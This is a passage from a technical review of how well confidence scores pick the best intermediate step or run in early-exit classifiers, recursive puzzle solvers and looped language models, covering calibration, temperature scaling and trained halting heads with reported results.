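At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Square roots raise small probabilities relative to large ones. In step 2, two small probabilities gain at the expense of the top option, while step 1 has only one serious competitor. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three images and four classes, in which the order changes at a temperature of 0.3 and changes differently at 3.

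When confidence is averaged over positions, a change in temperature can reverse the order of two steps even if each position has only two options. Suppose one step has top probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.6 at two positions, and another has 0.82 at both. The means are 0.80 and 0.82, but at a temperature of 2 they become 0.77 and 0.68. Taking the minimum over positions avoids this problem when there are only two options, because the smallest value stays the smallest at any temperature.

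Fitting a separate temperature for each step can correct overconfidence that grows from step to step. For a yes-or-no output, temperatures of 1.53, 1.58 and 2.68 would lower the confidences of 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95 in the table of errors to the true chances of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75. The rule would then choose step 2 again.

Using a separate temperature for each step does not help in the two calibrated examples. If the outputs are yes-or-no, the best temperature is 1 at every step, so the rule still scores 65% and 90%. Correcting those failures requires using the confidences at all steps together to estimate the chance that each step is right.

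### Averaging when every position must be right

The mean and the product can rank two outputs differently, as in the earlier example of a maze with 100 pixels. Which of them makes the better choice depends on whether errors at different positions come together. Suppose that the network's probability at each of 100 positions is accurate, and that two steps give these outputs:

| Top probabilities | Mean | Product |
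|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 96 positions at 0.999, four at 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.118 |
| Step 2: 100 positions at 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.163 |

Choosing by the mean selects step 1, which has fewer wrong positions on average (1.7 against 1.8). But if errors are independent, step 2 is more likely to solve the whole maze.

But the four uncertain positions might all belong to one detour that is either on the path or not, so that they are all correct or all wrong. The chance that step 1 solves the maze is then 0.908 × 0.6, or about 0.55. If the errors at step 2 are independent, choosing the step by the mean is now better than choosing it by the product.

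When the mean is very close to 1, it becomes informative whatever the dependence. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors. For n positions with mean confidence c, this gives

P(every position is right) ≥ 1 − n(1 − c)

The formula again assumes that the probability at each position is accurate. The maze images that Schwarzschild and colleagues used have 1,024 pixels, so the mean has to exceed 0.99902 before the formula guarantees anything. Raising it slightly to 0.9999 guarantees at least an 89% chance that the whole image is correct.

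Positions can also differ in confidence for reasons that have little to do with correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that language models were more certain of punctuation, symbols and digits than of ordinary words, and more certain of the later pieces of a word than of the first. For four of their five models, the score ranked responses to the same question best when they averaged over only the final answer, not the reasoning. Similarly, in the chess calculation, averaging over the two squares of the move worked better than averaging over the whole board.

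### Calibration and early exit

Kubaty and colleagues studied image classifiers with readouts at several depths, called exits. The classifiers used the threshold rule, which researchers had widely assumed would work better if each exit were better calibrated. Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibrating each exit is not enough, because calibration at one exit doesn't account for what the other exits can do.

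If every exit gave the true probability of each class for every image, all the exits would make identical predictions, and there would be no reason to go past the first. Multiple exits are useful only if their predictions differ, so their probabilities must be wrong in different ways.

Weaker calibration allows such differences because it requires probabilities to be accurate only on average over groups of images, such as all images with the same confidence. Kubaty and colleagues prove that if each exit splits the previous exit's groups into finer ones, later exits improve on earlier ones, on average within each group. The example with groups A and B doesn't meet this condition, because step 1 separates the two groups and step 2 combines them.

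The 100 yes-or-no problems meet this condition. Step 1 treats them all alike, and step 2 splits them into groups of 85 and 15. The probabilities at step 2 reflect everything step 1 used, so in both groups its answer is at least as likely to be right as step 1's. The condition that makes later exits better is therefore a reason to report the last step, since the highest-confidence rule can only match or lower its accuracy.

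Kubaty and colleagues compared three versions of each classifier: the original, one with a temperature fitted separately at each exit, and one with a small added network that computed a new confidence from the probabilities at the current and earlier exits. They trained this network to predict whether stopping was the best decision, meaning that either the current answer was right or no later one would be.

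These are the results on CIFAR-100 for MSDNet, a network designed for early exits, with accuracy at three levels of average computation:

| Version | Average ECE | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 71.4% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.02 | 71.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Added network | 0.15 | 73.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but improved accuracy by half a point at most. The added network did better at every level despite an ECE of 0.15. In another test, Kubaty and colleagues deliberately made the classifier overconfident by multiplying the fitted temperatures by 0.3, and it balanced accuracy and computation better than the calibrated version.

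The threshold at each exit was set so that a chosen share of images would stop there. A correction that kept the images in the same order of confidence would therefore have had no effect. With 100 classes, temperature scaling changes that order, so it could have an effect.

Part of this evidence does not apply to the highest-confidence rule. The added network learns to give high confidence to an image that no exit can classify correctly, because stopping at once saves computation. The highest-confidence rule runs every step anyway, and its choice makes no difference when every step is wrong.

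In a comparison more relevant to the rule, Kubaty and colleagues used a different classifier and image set, and trained the same kind of added network to predict only whether the current answer was right. At half the computation, accuracy was 63.0% with temperature scaling, 63.5% with this simpler target and 64.1% with the full target, so about half the gain over temperature scaling came from better prediction of correctness. That share was smaller at 25% of the computation and larger at 75%.

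Users of the threshold rule can also set the threshold directly on labelled problems. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) lists methods that do this with statistical guarantees.

### Making quality rise with every exit

Another approach is to change the outputs so that more computation does not make them worse. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered devices that may have to stop a classifier at any moment. They wanted the answer for every image to improve from exit to exit, and found that existing classifiers fell well short. On CIFAR-100, MSDNet's accuracy rose with depth on average, but on about a quarter of the test images the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 at some point. On one image, that probability was about 0.75 at the second exit, near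 zero at the fourth, about 0.8 at the next two, and near zero again at the last.

One of their two remedies was the highest-confidence rule itself, under the name "Caching Anytime". They noted that earlier work on such classifiers had overlooked this option and simply returned the latest prediction. The table shows its effect on MSDNet, as percentages of test images:

| Result | Prediction returned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
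|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer turns wrong at a later exit | latest | 8.2 | 29.2 | 15.1 |
| | most confident so far | 2.2 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| No right answer at any exit | latest | 3.6 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| | most confident so far | 5.5 | 18.6 | 25.6 |

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, the rule prevented most of the losses, but it also blocked some right answers. On CIFAR-100, 18.6% of images never received a right answer under the rule, compared with 12.6% when the program returned the latest prediction. For the 6.0% of images that make up the difference, the network produced a right answer at some exit, but an earlier wrong answer had at least as much confidence. Overconfident early readouts cause these errors. Average accuracy under the rule stayed close to that of the original network.

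The other remedy, "Product Anytime", combines the exits instead of choosing among them. At each exit, it sets negative logits to zero, multiplies the results for each class across all exits so far, giving later exits more weight, and rescales the products to add up to 1. A class whose logit is zero or below at any exit stays at zero from then on, so the set of possible classes can only shrink.

Jazbec and colleagues first considered a stricter version, in which each exit only votes for or against a class, and proved that the probability of any class that survives to the end can never fall. The top probability cannot fall either, so the highest-confidence rule always selects the latest exit, apart from ties. The strict version lost too much accuracy because it gives all surviving classes equal probability. The practical version lacks the guarantee, but on ImageNet the probability of the true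 class did not fall by more than 0.01 for any test image.

Both remedies improved stability without a similar gain in accuracy. In each case, the gap between the oracle accuracy and the last exit's accuracy shrank mainly because the oracle accuracy fell, so the modified networks lost fewer right answers partly because they found fewer. The product also works less well with few classes, and Jazbec and colleagues recommend the highest-confidence rule when there are fewer than five. That would include mazes and prefix sums, where each position has only two options.

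They also tried calibrating MSDNet with temperature scaling and two other methods before applying the rule. The true class then lost probability on fewer images than with the rule alone, and they attribute this to the rule making better choices about which prediction to keep. Calibration can therefore help the rule in practice, though it guarantees nothing. On CIFAR-100, none of these combinations was as stable as the product.

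## What puzzle and image solvers show

Since 2021, most tests of using confidence to choose a network's answer to a puzzle have compared several runs on the same one. Few have compared the steps of a single run, as the highest-confidence rule does. A confidence score can work well for choosing among runs but badly for choosing among steps.

### Choosing among runs

In C-voting, Kubo and colleagues start the same network from K different random states. Each run takes T steps, and the program reports the final answer of the run with the highest confidence:

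confidence of run k = average over the blank cells of the largest probability at step T

The method requires a network that can start from random states, such as AKOrN (Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons), whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Its equations define an energy, a number that tends to fall during a run, and AKOrN's developers reported the run with the lowest final energy.

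Kubo and colleagues trained AKOrN on 9,000 Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 given digits, then tested it on Sudoku-hard, where boards have 17 to 34. With 4,096 runs per board, choosing by confidence solved 94.4% of the boards. AKOrN's developers reported 89.5% for choosing by energy. Choosing by confidence also solved more boards when Kubo and colleagues applied both methods to the same trained network, and again on Sudoku-extreme, a set of harder puzzles.

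ItrSA++ is a network with about 3 million weights, built for voting. With C-voting, it solved 95.2% of Sudoku-extreme puzzles and 78.6% of Maze-hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes that require finding a shortest path. An earlier network nine times the size had scored 55.0% and 74.5% with one run per problem. That comparison combines the effects of the new network and of voting. A separate table lists ItrSA++ at 63.2% on Sudoku-extreme, probably without voting. If so, voting added 32 percentage points.

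Accuracy rose with the number of runs on all three test sets, but much less on the mazes. Without the oracle accuracy (the share of problems that at least one run solved), it is unclear how many right answers choosing by confidence missed.

Kubo and colleagues also tested two changes to how the score is computed. First, they replaced the mean top probability with the sum of log probabilities, which ranks runs in the same order as the product. This made almost no difference on Sudoku-extreme and changed accuracy on the mazes by about 0.1%. Second, they varied the temperature while choosing among 16 runs. ECE was lowest at a temperature of 2, but the share of correct cells barely changed.

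Plots of confidence for 32 random starts suggest why voting helped less on mazes. On Sudoku-extreme, wrong answers had lower confidence than right ones, and their confidence varied more from start to start. On Maze-hard, confidence varied little even for wrong answers and was not noticeably lower for them than for right ones.

### From runs to steps

C-voting compares all runs at the same step, so it is less exposed than the highest-confidence rule to overconfidence that grows from step to step. Plots by Kubo and colleagues show that confidence in ItrSA++ rose with the number of steps whether the final answer was right or wrong. On such runs, the highest-confidence rule would choose the last step or one close to it. That would usually be a good choice for ItrSA++, because its accuracy also rose with more steps.

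The results support average confidence as a score for whole Sudoku boards, at least when all candidates have run for the same number of steps. Choosing among runs can help more than choosing among steps if different random starts lead to very different answers, because neighbouring steps often give the same answer.

### Training the most certain step to be right

The Continuous Thought Machine, a network developed by the company Sakana AI (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, *Continuous Thought Machines*, 2025), is trained with this kind of selection in mind. Each neuron has its own small network that processes its recent inputs, and the readout uses a record of how pairs of neurons have been active together during the run. The version for ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 classes, takes 50 steps.

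Its measure of certainty is based on entropy:

C(t) = 1 − (entropy of p(t)) / log(number of classes)

C(t) is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when all classes are equally likely. Let ℓ(t) be the usual negative-log loss at step t. For each training image, the total loss uses only two steps:

t₁ = the step with the lowest ℓ(t)

t₂ = the step with the highest C(t)

L = (ℓ(t₁) + ℓ(t₂)) / 2

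The first term improves the network's best answer, wherever in the run it appears. The second penalises a step that is very certain and wrong. The table shows an invented run on a yes-or-no problem:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Loss | 1.20 | 0.22 | 2.30 |

Step 2 has the lowest loss, but step 3 is the most certain, so L = (0.22 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.26. If training reduces the top probability at step 3 to 0.75, step 2 then has both the lowest loss and the highest certainty, and L falls to 0.22. Training can also lower L by making the prediction at step 3 correct.

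A wrong answer at any step other than t₁ and t₂ adds nothing to the loss, which suits a rule that reports only the answer from the most certain step.

On ImageNet, the model classified 72.47% of validation images correctly. Darlow and colleagues also compared ways of getting an answer from the model's steps, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the five most probable. Up to about step 15, the latest prediction was a sensible choice. After that, the most certain prediction so far did better. An unweighted average of the logits over all steps did worst. This is direct evidence that choosing a step by certainty can beat reporting the latest one, although this network's training rewarded certainty at the right steps.

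The calibration results are harder to apply to the rule because they use the chosen class's average probability over all steps so far. Darlow and colleagues plot this average against accuracy and describe the model's calibration as very good. If a class has probabilities of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 at three steps, the average is 0.72, but a rule that picks the most certain step would report 0.95. If the average matches the accuracy, the probability at the most certain step is probably too high.

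### Why certainty rises in the Continuous Thought Machine

In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) analysed the released ImageNet model on 1,000 images, one per class. Average certainty rose from 0.48 at the start to 0.95 at step 50, mostly in the first ten steps. Certainty typically peaked late, at a median step of 39.

Most of this rise in certainty came from growth in the logits. When Hannagan rescaled the logits to the same overall size at every step, certainty was between 0.88 and 0.97 from the first step on. Growing logits act like a temperature that falls from step to step, so choosing by confidence favours late steps.

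In another experiment on 512 images, Hannagan froze the internal state after step 4 but let the record behind the readout keep accumulating. By step 50, certainty was slightly higher than in a normal run (0.98 against 0.95), yet accuracy had fallen from 73% to 28%. Freezing the state after step 10 or 20 reduced accuracy to 2–3%, while certainty stayed roughly level. The experiment shows that certainty can stay high or even rise while accuracy falls. It doesn't estimate how often the rule fails, because the model's state does not freeze in normal use.

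The choice of step can matter even late in a normal run. At step 16, the predicted class differed from the final one on 12% of images, and at step 40 it still differed on 8%.

### Heads that predict whether an answer is right

Instead of using the answer's own probabilities, a network can have a separate output that predicts whether the answer is right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, added such an output to a puzzle solver with 27 million weights (the larger network in the ItrSA++ comparison). The model, or HRM, has two modules that update at different rates. After each step, which consists of several updates of both modules, a small layer called a head gives one value for halting and another for continuing. Their training targets are:

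halt target at step t = 1 if the whole answer is right, otherwise 0

continue target at step t = the larger of the halt and continue values at step t+1

The halt value estimates whether the current answer is right, and the continue value estimates whether a later answer will be. The model halts when the halt value exceeds the continue value, provided it has taken a minimum number of steps, which varies at random. The continue target has a slightly different form at the maximum number of steps.

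Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM, and kept only the halt target. If q(t) is the head's probability that the answer is right, the loss at each step is:

loss(t) = loss on the answer + B(t)

B(t) = −log q(t) if the whole answer is right, or −log(1 − q(t)) if it is wrong

If the head cannot distinguish between ten states and seven of them give right answers, B is lowest on average when q is 0.7. Training therefore pushes q towards the chance that the whole answer is right. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-extreme puzzles, and 86.1% with the continue value restored. Restoring it requires a second pass through the network at each training step.

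Both models use the head mainly to save training time, by moving on to a new puzzle once the head predicts that the current answer is right. In standard tests, they run all 16 steps and report the last step's answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) let HRM stop early during testing when the head's output passed a threshold. This is a version of the threshold rule that uses a trained score.

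### Choosing outputs with a trained head

TRM always gives the same sequence of answers to the same puzzle. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) gets different candidates without retraining the models, by adding random noise to the internal state at every step. It runs each puzzle 100 times (20 for N-Queens) and reports the final answer that the head scores highest.

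| Task | One run without noise | Most common answer | Highest head score | Oracle accuracy over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-extreme | 87.3% | – | 98.75% | 99.06% |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, five puzzle types | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| N-Queens, 16 × 16 | 48.1% | 43.1% | 75.5% | 82.1% |
| Maze-hard | 83.8% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 95.7% |

On the first three tasks, the head found most of the right answers that the runs produced. In N-Queens, the solver must complete a board so that no queen attacks another. Many boards have several solutions, so correct runs are split among them, while wrong runs often give the same invalid board. The most common answer is therefore often wrong, but the head can still give a high score to a right answer that appears only once.

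On Sudoku-extreme, the head had no clear advantage over voting. In a smaller test with 25 runs, choosing by head score and voting for the most common answer both reached 98.5% accuracy at best. When Sghaier and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy with the head fell to 80.0%, while accuracy with voting stayed within four points of its best. The share of puzzles with at least one correct run hardly changed, so the head scored wrong answers highest on many puzzles that the model could solve. Noise that large probably produced states unlike those the head was trained on.

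A head can also reduce computation. On the Pencil Puzzle Bench problems, doing runs one at a time and stopping at the first score above 0.9 gave 94.9% accuracy and took an average of 76 steps per puzzle instead of 1,600. Doing 50 runs at once with the same threshold gave 92.3% accuracy. Larger groups were more likely to include a wrong run that scored high early.

Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, ran three trained TRMs on four rotations of each Sudoku and chose among the 12 runs by when the head's probability passed 0.5. Reporting the first run to halt solved 97.2% of puzzles and took 18.5 steps per puzzle in total. Averaging the output probabilities across all 12 runs solved 91.5% and took 192 steps. The comparison shows that halting time is useful, but Dillon did not test choosing the run with the highest confidence.

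When at least one run halted at the first step, the answer was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 78% for puzzles that took eight or more steps. Runs halt sooner on easy puzzles, so this gap partly reflects differences in puzzle difficulty.

Other 2026 work uses the head during a run. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* uses it to reweight noisy runs while they are still in progress. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* uses it to decide which puzzles should get extra steps at higher numerical precision. Across 20 compressed Sudoku models, accuracy was 73.2% with this method, compared with 71.3% when the same number of puzzles got extra steps at random. This result is about ranking different puzzles rather than different answers to the same puzzle.

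### A trained head within one run

The closest test of using a trained head to choose among the steps of a single run seems to be a baseline in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026). An ordinary TRM ran for 20 steps, and the program reported the output with the highest head score. This method solved 87.85% of 49,152 Sudoku-extreme puzzles. The TRM of Sghaier and colleagues scored 87.28% when they reported the last of 16 steps, but the models and test puzzles differed, so the gap of about half a point is weak evidence about the value of choosing a step.

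There may be little to gain on such tasks, because TRM seldom loses a right answer. In noisy runs on 500 N-Queens boards, 98.2% of those that reached a valid solution kept it through step 32. Tapa, a grid-shading puzzle, may be an exception, though the set has only 26 puzzles. Without noise, TRM solved 15 of them (57.7%) at step 16 and 11 (42.3%) at step 1,600.

### Trained scores compared with output probabilities

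It would be useful to score the same outputs with both the head and average output probability. Sghaier and colleagues compared the head only with voting and random choice. Their 98.75% on Sudoku-extreme is higher than the 95.2% that Kubo and colleagues got with C-voting, but the two results come from different networks, and TRM already scored 87.3% with one run.

In principle, the head has the better target, because it learns to predict the chance that the whole board is right. Dillon found that a failed Sudoku typically had 78 to 80 of its 81 cells right. Suppose a network gives probability 1 to its digits in 79 cells and 0.5 to each of the two ways of placing the last two digits. Its average confidence is (79 + 2 × 0.5) / 81 = 0.988, but the chance that the whole board is right is only 0.5.

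Average confidence needs no extra training and works with any network that has a readout for each step. A head has to be trained on labelled answers, and its training may not cover the states in which it is later used. Early halting makes this worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM averaged fewer than two steps per Sudoku-extreme puzzle during training. A head trained this way gets few examples of late steps on puzzles the network has already solved, so it has little data for learning to detect when a right answer has been lost.

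Both scores worked poorly on Maze-hard, partly because each maze has several shortest paths but the answer key contains only one. When Sghaier and colleagues accepted any shortest path, the accuracy of a single TRM run rose from 83.8% to 90.8%, so more than two fifths of its apparent errors were valid answers. The head still recovered only 0.5 of the 7.2 points between a single run and the oracle accuracy. Its training may have contributed, since its targets came from the same key and valid alternative paths would have been labelled wrong. Some of the confident errors in the plots by Kubo and colleagues may also be valid paths, since they come from the same set of mazes.

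## What looped language models show

Looped language models are iterative networks that loop through the same block of layers several times before they predict each token (a word or part of a word). Ouro is a family of such models trained with four loops per token. Its version with 1.4 billion weights has 24 layers in the repeated block.

SanSi, which builds on that version, provides the most detailed measurements of confidence from loop to loop. Gan and colleagues left Ouro's weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, shared by all eight loops, plus a separate readout for each loop. The prompt labels the answer options with letters, and each readout gives a probability for each letter. Each readout also divides its scores by its own trained number, which works like a temperature.

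The 10,027 test questions come from 59 sources. The model can work out an answer to 9,645 of them. The other 382 lack the necessary evidence, and SanSi is right on these only if it gives no option a high probability.

### Confidence and accuracy at each loop

In the table below, accuracy, average confidence and ECE are for the answerable questions. The other columns are for the 8,879 questions with a single correct option.

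| Loop | Accuracy | Average confidence | When right | When wrong | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 0.683 | 0.769 | 0.567 | 0.760 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 66.3% | 0.750 | 0.822 | 0.619 | 0.777 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0.780 | 0.847 | 0.634 | 0.788 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 71.2% | 0.793 | 0.857 | 0.647 | 0.788 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 71.7% | 0.802 | 0.866 | 0.656 | 0.793 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 71.6% | 0.805 | 0.869 | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.093 |

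Confidence rises almost as much on wrong answers as on right ones, so the gap in confidence between them stays near 0.20 and the AUROC improves only slightly. ECE falls until loop 3 because accuracy rises faster than confidence, then climbs because confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off. A larger version of SanSi, with 2.7 billion weights, shows the same rise in confidence on right and wrong answers.

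SanSi is overconfident at every loop. The excess of average confidence over accuracy is 0.105 at loop 1, 0.080 at loop 3 and 0.090 at loop 8. Differences this small would rarely change which loop has the highest confidence, but the average hides larger ones:

| Test questions | Accuracy, loop 1 | Accuracy, loop 8 | ECE, loop 1 | ECE, loop 3 | ECE, loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training sources | 76.3% | 86.6% | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
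| Harder or reworded versions of training questions | 61.1% | 67.7% | 0.053 | 0.119 | 0.149 |
| Questions from unfamiliar sources | 50.8% | 68.0% | 0.156 | 0.086 | 0.092 |

On unfamiliar sources, calibration is worst at the first loop, where the model is often confident and wrong, so the highest-confidence rule could keep an early wrong answer. On harder versions of familiar questions, calibration gets worse as the loops continue, which makes the rule more likely to pick a late loop. Fitting one temperature per loop could not fully correct both errors, because the two kinds of question need different temperatures at the same loop.

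### Questions on which the answer changes

Gan and colleagues also grouped the 8,879 questions by whether the answer ever changed after loop 1:

| Answer over the eight loops | Share of questions | Confidence, loop 1 | Confidence, loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes, right | 48.0% | 0.805 | 0.924 |
| Never changes, wrong | 9.5% | 0.669 | 0.782 |
| Changes, right at loop 8 | 24.7% | 0.567 | 0.763 |
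| Changes, wrong at loop 8 | 17.7% | 0.530 | 0.595 |

Wrong answers that stay the same in every loop end with higher confidence (0.782) than right answers the model reaches by changing its answer (0.763). This is a problem for anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to trust. It does not affect the choice of loop, because every loop gives the same wrong answer.

On questions where the answer changes, average confidence rises by 0.20 if the answer at loop 8 is right and by 0.07 if it is wrong. The larger rise for right answers is a good sign for the highest-confidence rule. But for some of the questions answered wrong at loop 8, no loop gave the right answer, and the averages do not show how often an earlier right answer had the highest confidence.

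Among all the answerable questions, SanSi is right at every loop on 46.7% and wrong at every loop on 16.7%. Oracle accuracy is therefore 83.3%, against 71.6% at loop 8. The remaining 36.6% are mixed:

- 20.0% go from wrong to right once and stay right.
- 6.5% go from right to wrong once and stay wrong.
- 10.1% move between right and wrong more than once.

Loop 8, the last loop, is right on 71.6% of questions. Subtracting the 46.7% that every loop gets right leaves 24.9%, which is 68% of the mixed questions. The most confident loop must therefore be right on more than 68% of the mixed questions to beat the last loop on answerable questions.

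Between loop 1 and loop 8, 21.0% of answers change from wrong to right and 7.3% change from right to wrong. Returning to loop 1 indiscriminately would therefore lose almost three right answers for each one it recovered.

### What the highest-confidence rule would probably do

Gan and colleagues tested the threshold rule, which did no better than a fixed number of loops. They did not test the highest-confidence rule, so any claim about how it would perform is an inference from the averages.

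Since average confidence rises at every loop, the rule would probably choose a late loop on most questions, and often the last one. Its accuracy on answerable questions would then be close to 72%, because accuracy changes by only about half a point after loop 4. The rule would favour the last loop only slightly over the other late loops, since average confidence rises by just 0.012 from loop 4 to loop 8. The choice among these loops would make little difference, because 90.2% of the answers are the same at loop 4 and loop 8.

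Gan and colleagues print the probabilities at every loop for four questions, so it is possible to apply the rule to those:

| Question | Loop 1 | Loop 8 | Rule reports | Last loop | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are some streets dustless? | "true", 0.83 | "unknown", 0.97 | "unknown" | right | right |
| 30,000 divided by 10, twice | "3", 0.60 | "300", 0.91 | "300" | right | right |
| Does the sentence say when Europe was fully forested? | "yes", 0.98 | "no", 0.89 | "yes" | wrong | right |
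| Is the applicant old enough? (age missing) | "yes", 0.97 | "yes", 0.58 | "yes", 0.97 | right | wrong |

Gan and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations, so both methods' score of three out of four is not an estimate of accuracy. The rule is meant to recover right answers like the one to the question about Europe, which appears early and has the highest confidence.

The last question omits the sentence that gave the applicant's age. A response counts as right if its top probability is below (1 + 1/K)/2 for K options, which is 0.75 here. SanSi's top probability falls below that threshold by the second loop, but the rule reports the 0.97 from the first.

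Across all 382 questions that lack evidence, SanSi's top probability is too high on 27.1% at loop 1 and on 17.5% at loop 8. The rule reports the highest of the eight confidences, so it must be wrong on at least 27.1% of these questions. That error rate would lower accuracy on the full test set by nearly 0.4 points compared with loop 8, and the rule would have to gain at least that much on the answerable questions to break even.

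Gan and colleagues stored the probabilities from every loop to test the threshold rule. They could use the same data to test the highest-confidence rule without running the model again.

### Three corrections for overconfidence

Gan and colleagues tested several ways to make SanSi's probabilities more accurate. Three of them affect the choice of loop differently:

| Correction | ECE without it | ECE with it | Can it change the chosen loop? |
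|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the probabilities of the eight loops | 0.093 | 0.044 | It replaces the choice |
| One temperature fitted on labelled questions | 0.093 | 0.026 | Only with three or more options |
| A Brier term in the training loss | 0.104 | 0.093 | Yes |

Averaging the outputs of all eight loops removes the need to choose one. It needs no labelled data, and its accuracy is 71.8%, compared with 72.0% at loop 8. On the question about Europe, the average still gives the wrong answer, "no", but with a confidence of 0.66 instead of 0.89. On the question about the applicant, the average for "yes" is 0.71, which counts as right because it is below the limit of 0.75. In these two cases, the average reflects some of the disagreement or doubt between loops, which the highest-confidence rule ignores.

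The fitted temperature averaged 1.47, which lowers a confidence of 0.90 on a yes-or-no question to about 0.82. Gan and colleagues fitted it for loop 8, so the entry in the table is based on using the same temperature at every loop. They do not report fitting each loop separately, which could change the loop chosen for any question.

The low ECE of 0.026 also depends on which labelled questions are used to fit the temperature. When Gan and colleagues used only questions from the training sources, ECE on test questions from other sources was 0.060, compared with 0.049 for averaging.

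The Brier term adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target. With two options, the term is 0.02 for a right answer at 0.9 and 1.62 for a wrong one. Because the term changes the trained weights, it can change both the answers and the confidences at any loop. But it has little effect on the later rise in ECE, which from loop 3 to loop 8 is 0.011 with the term and 0.015 without it. The AUROC is about the same either way, so there is little reason to expect the term to improve the choice of loop.

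In one run, doubling the number of training steps raised accuracy at loop 8 from 71.3% to 72.2% but made calibration worse, with ECE rising from 0.099 to 0.163. This happened even though each readout had a trained scale. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* described the same combination of better accuracy and worse calibration in image classifiers.

### Confidence in eight looped models

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and calibration at every loop in eight models. Four belong to the Ouro family, including two "Thinking" versions with extra training in reasoning. The Ouro models and LoopUS receive the prompt only once, while Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo receive it again at every loop, like the recall networks of Bansal and colleagues.

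The test scored how well each loop predicts each next token of the prompt, because the true token is known there. It does not measure whether the model solves the problem in the prompt.

| Model | Loops run | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 6 | best at loop 3 or 4, then falls from 0.605 to 0.580 | 0.057 at its lowest, 0.087 at the last loop |
| Both Ouro Thinking models | 6 | best at loop 1 or 2 on most datasets | rises from 0.13–0.14 to 0.18–0.21 |
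| Huginn | 16 | rises from 0.454 to 0.620 | – |
| Parcae | 8 | rises by 2–4 points, then stays level | 0.054 at loop 1, 0.060 at the last |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | rises by 2–4 points, then stays level | 0.086 at loop 1, 0.083 at the last |

LoopUS made almost all its progress in one loop, when its accuracy went from 0.240 to 0.421.

The base Ouro models did best around the four loops used in training, and the two extra loops made them worse. The Thinking models are a worse case for the highest-confidence rule. In the smaller one, looping changed 7.0% of the tokens from wrong to right but 9.1% from right to wrong, and in the larger one the figures were 3.9% and 6.3%. The net effect in both models was that accuracy fell by a little over two points, while ECE rose by at least four. Average confidence probably rose as accuracy fell, so the rule would tend to choose the less accurate late loops.

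For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop gave the right prediction and the last loop did not. A better choice of loop could recover some of these correct predictions, but a majority vote over the loops was never better than the best single loop.

Olszowiec and colleagues also tracked the tokens in the models' own answers. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, the top choice after one loop was already the final one for 76–89% of these tokens. Most of the change in the probabilities (73–88%) came after the top choice had become final, and its lead over the runner-up kept growing. SanSi's confidence likewise keeps rising after its answer has stopped changing. On such tokens, the highest-confidence rule would tend to choose a late loop, but an earlier one would give the same output.

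### Confident errors at the first loops

Looped models that weren't trained to answer early can make confident errors in their first loops. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to memorise facts, such as birth city and employer, about 20,000 to 100,000 invented people. The models ran an 11-layer block four or eight times, and the main versions received a training signal only at the last loop.

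Massoli and colleagues then applied the threshold rule. With 100,000 people and a threshold of 0.5, the models stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average. Accuracy was 4% for the four-loop model and 1% for the eight-loop model, compared with about 80% when they ran every loop.

Higher thresholds did not fully solve the problem. With thresholds up to 0.999, the best accuracy for the eight-loop model was 73.9%, against 79.5% at the last loop. If confidence never reaches the threshold, the model gives the last loop's answer, so any loss in accuracy must come from early answers that reached it. Therefore, even at 0.999, at least 5.6% of the questions had a wrong early answer with confidence of at least 0.999 and a right answer at the last loop. The highest-confidence rule would also get these questions wrong unless a right answer at some loop had even higher confidence.

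Much of the problem came from the readout. Massoli and colleagues measured how much better a prediction was than guessing uniformly among K possible values:

M(t) = log₂ K − (log loss at loop t, in bits)

M is zero for a uniform guess and negative for anything worse. A value far below zero means the model gave the true value almost no probability. In eight models trained only at the last loop, average M after one loop ranged from −1.2 to −94.1 bits. With a separate decoder trained on the same internal states, M was between −0.6 and 5.3 bits, so some of the states already contained useful information that the model's own readout could not use.

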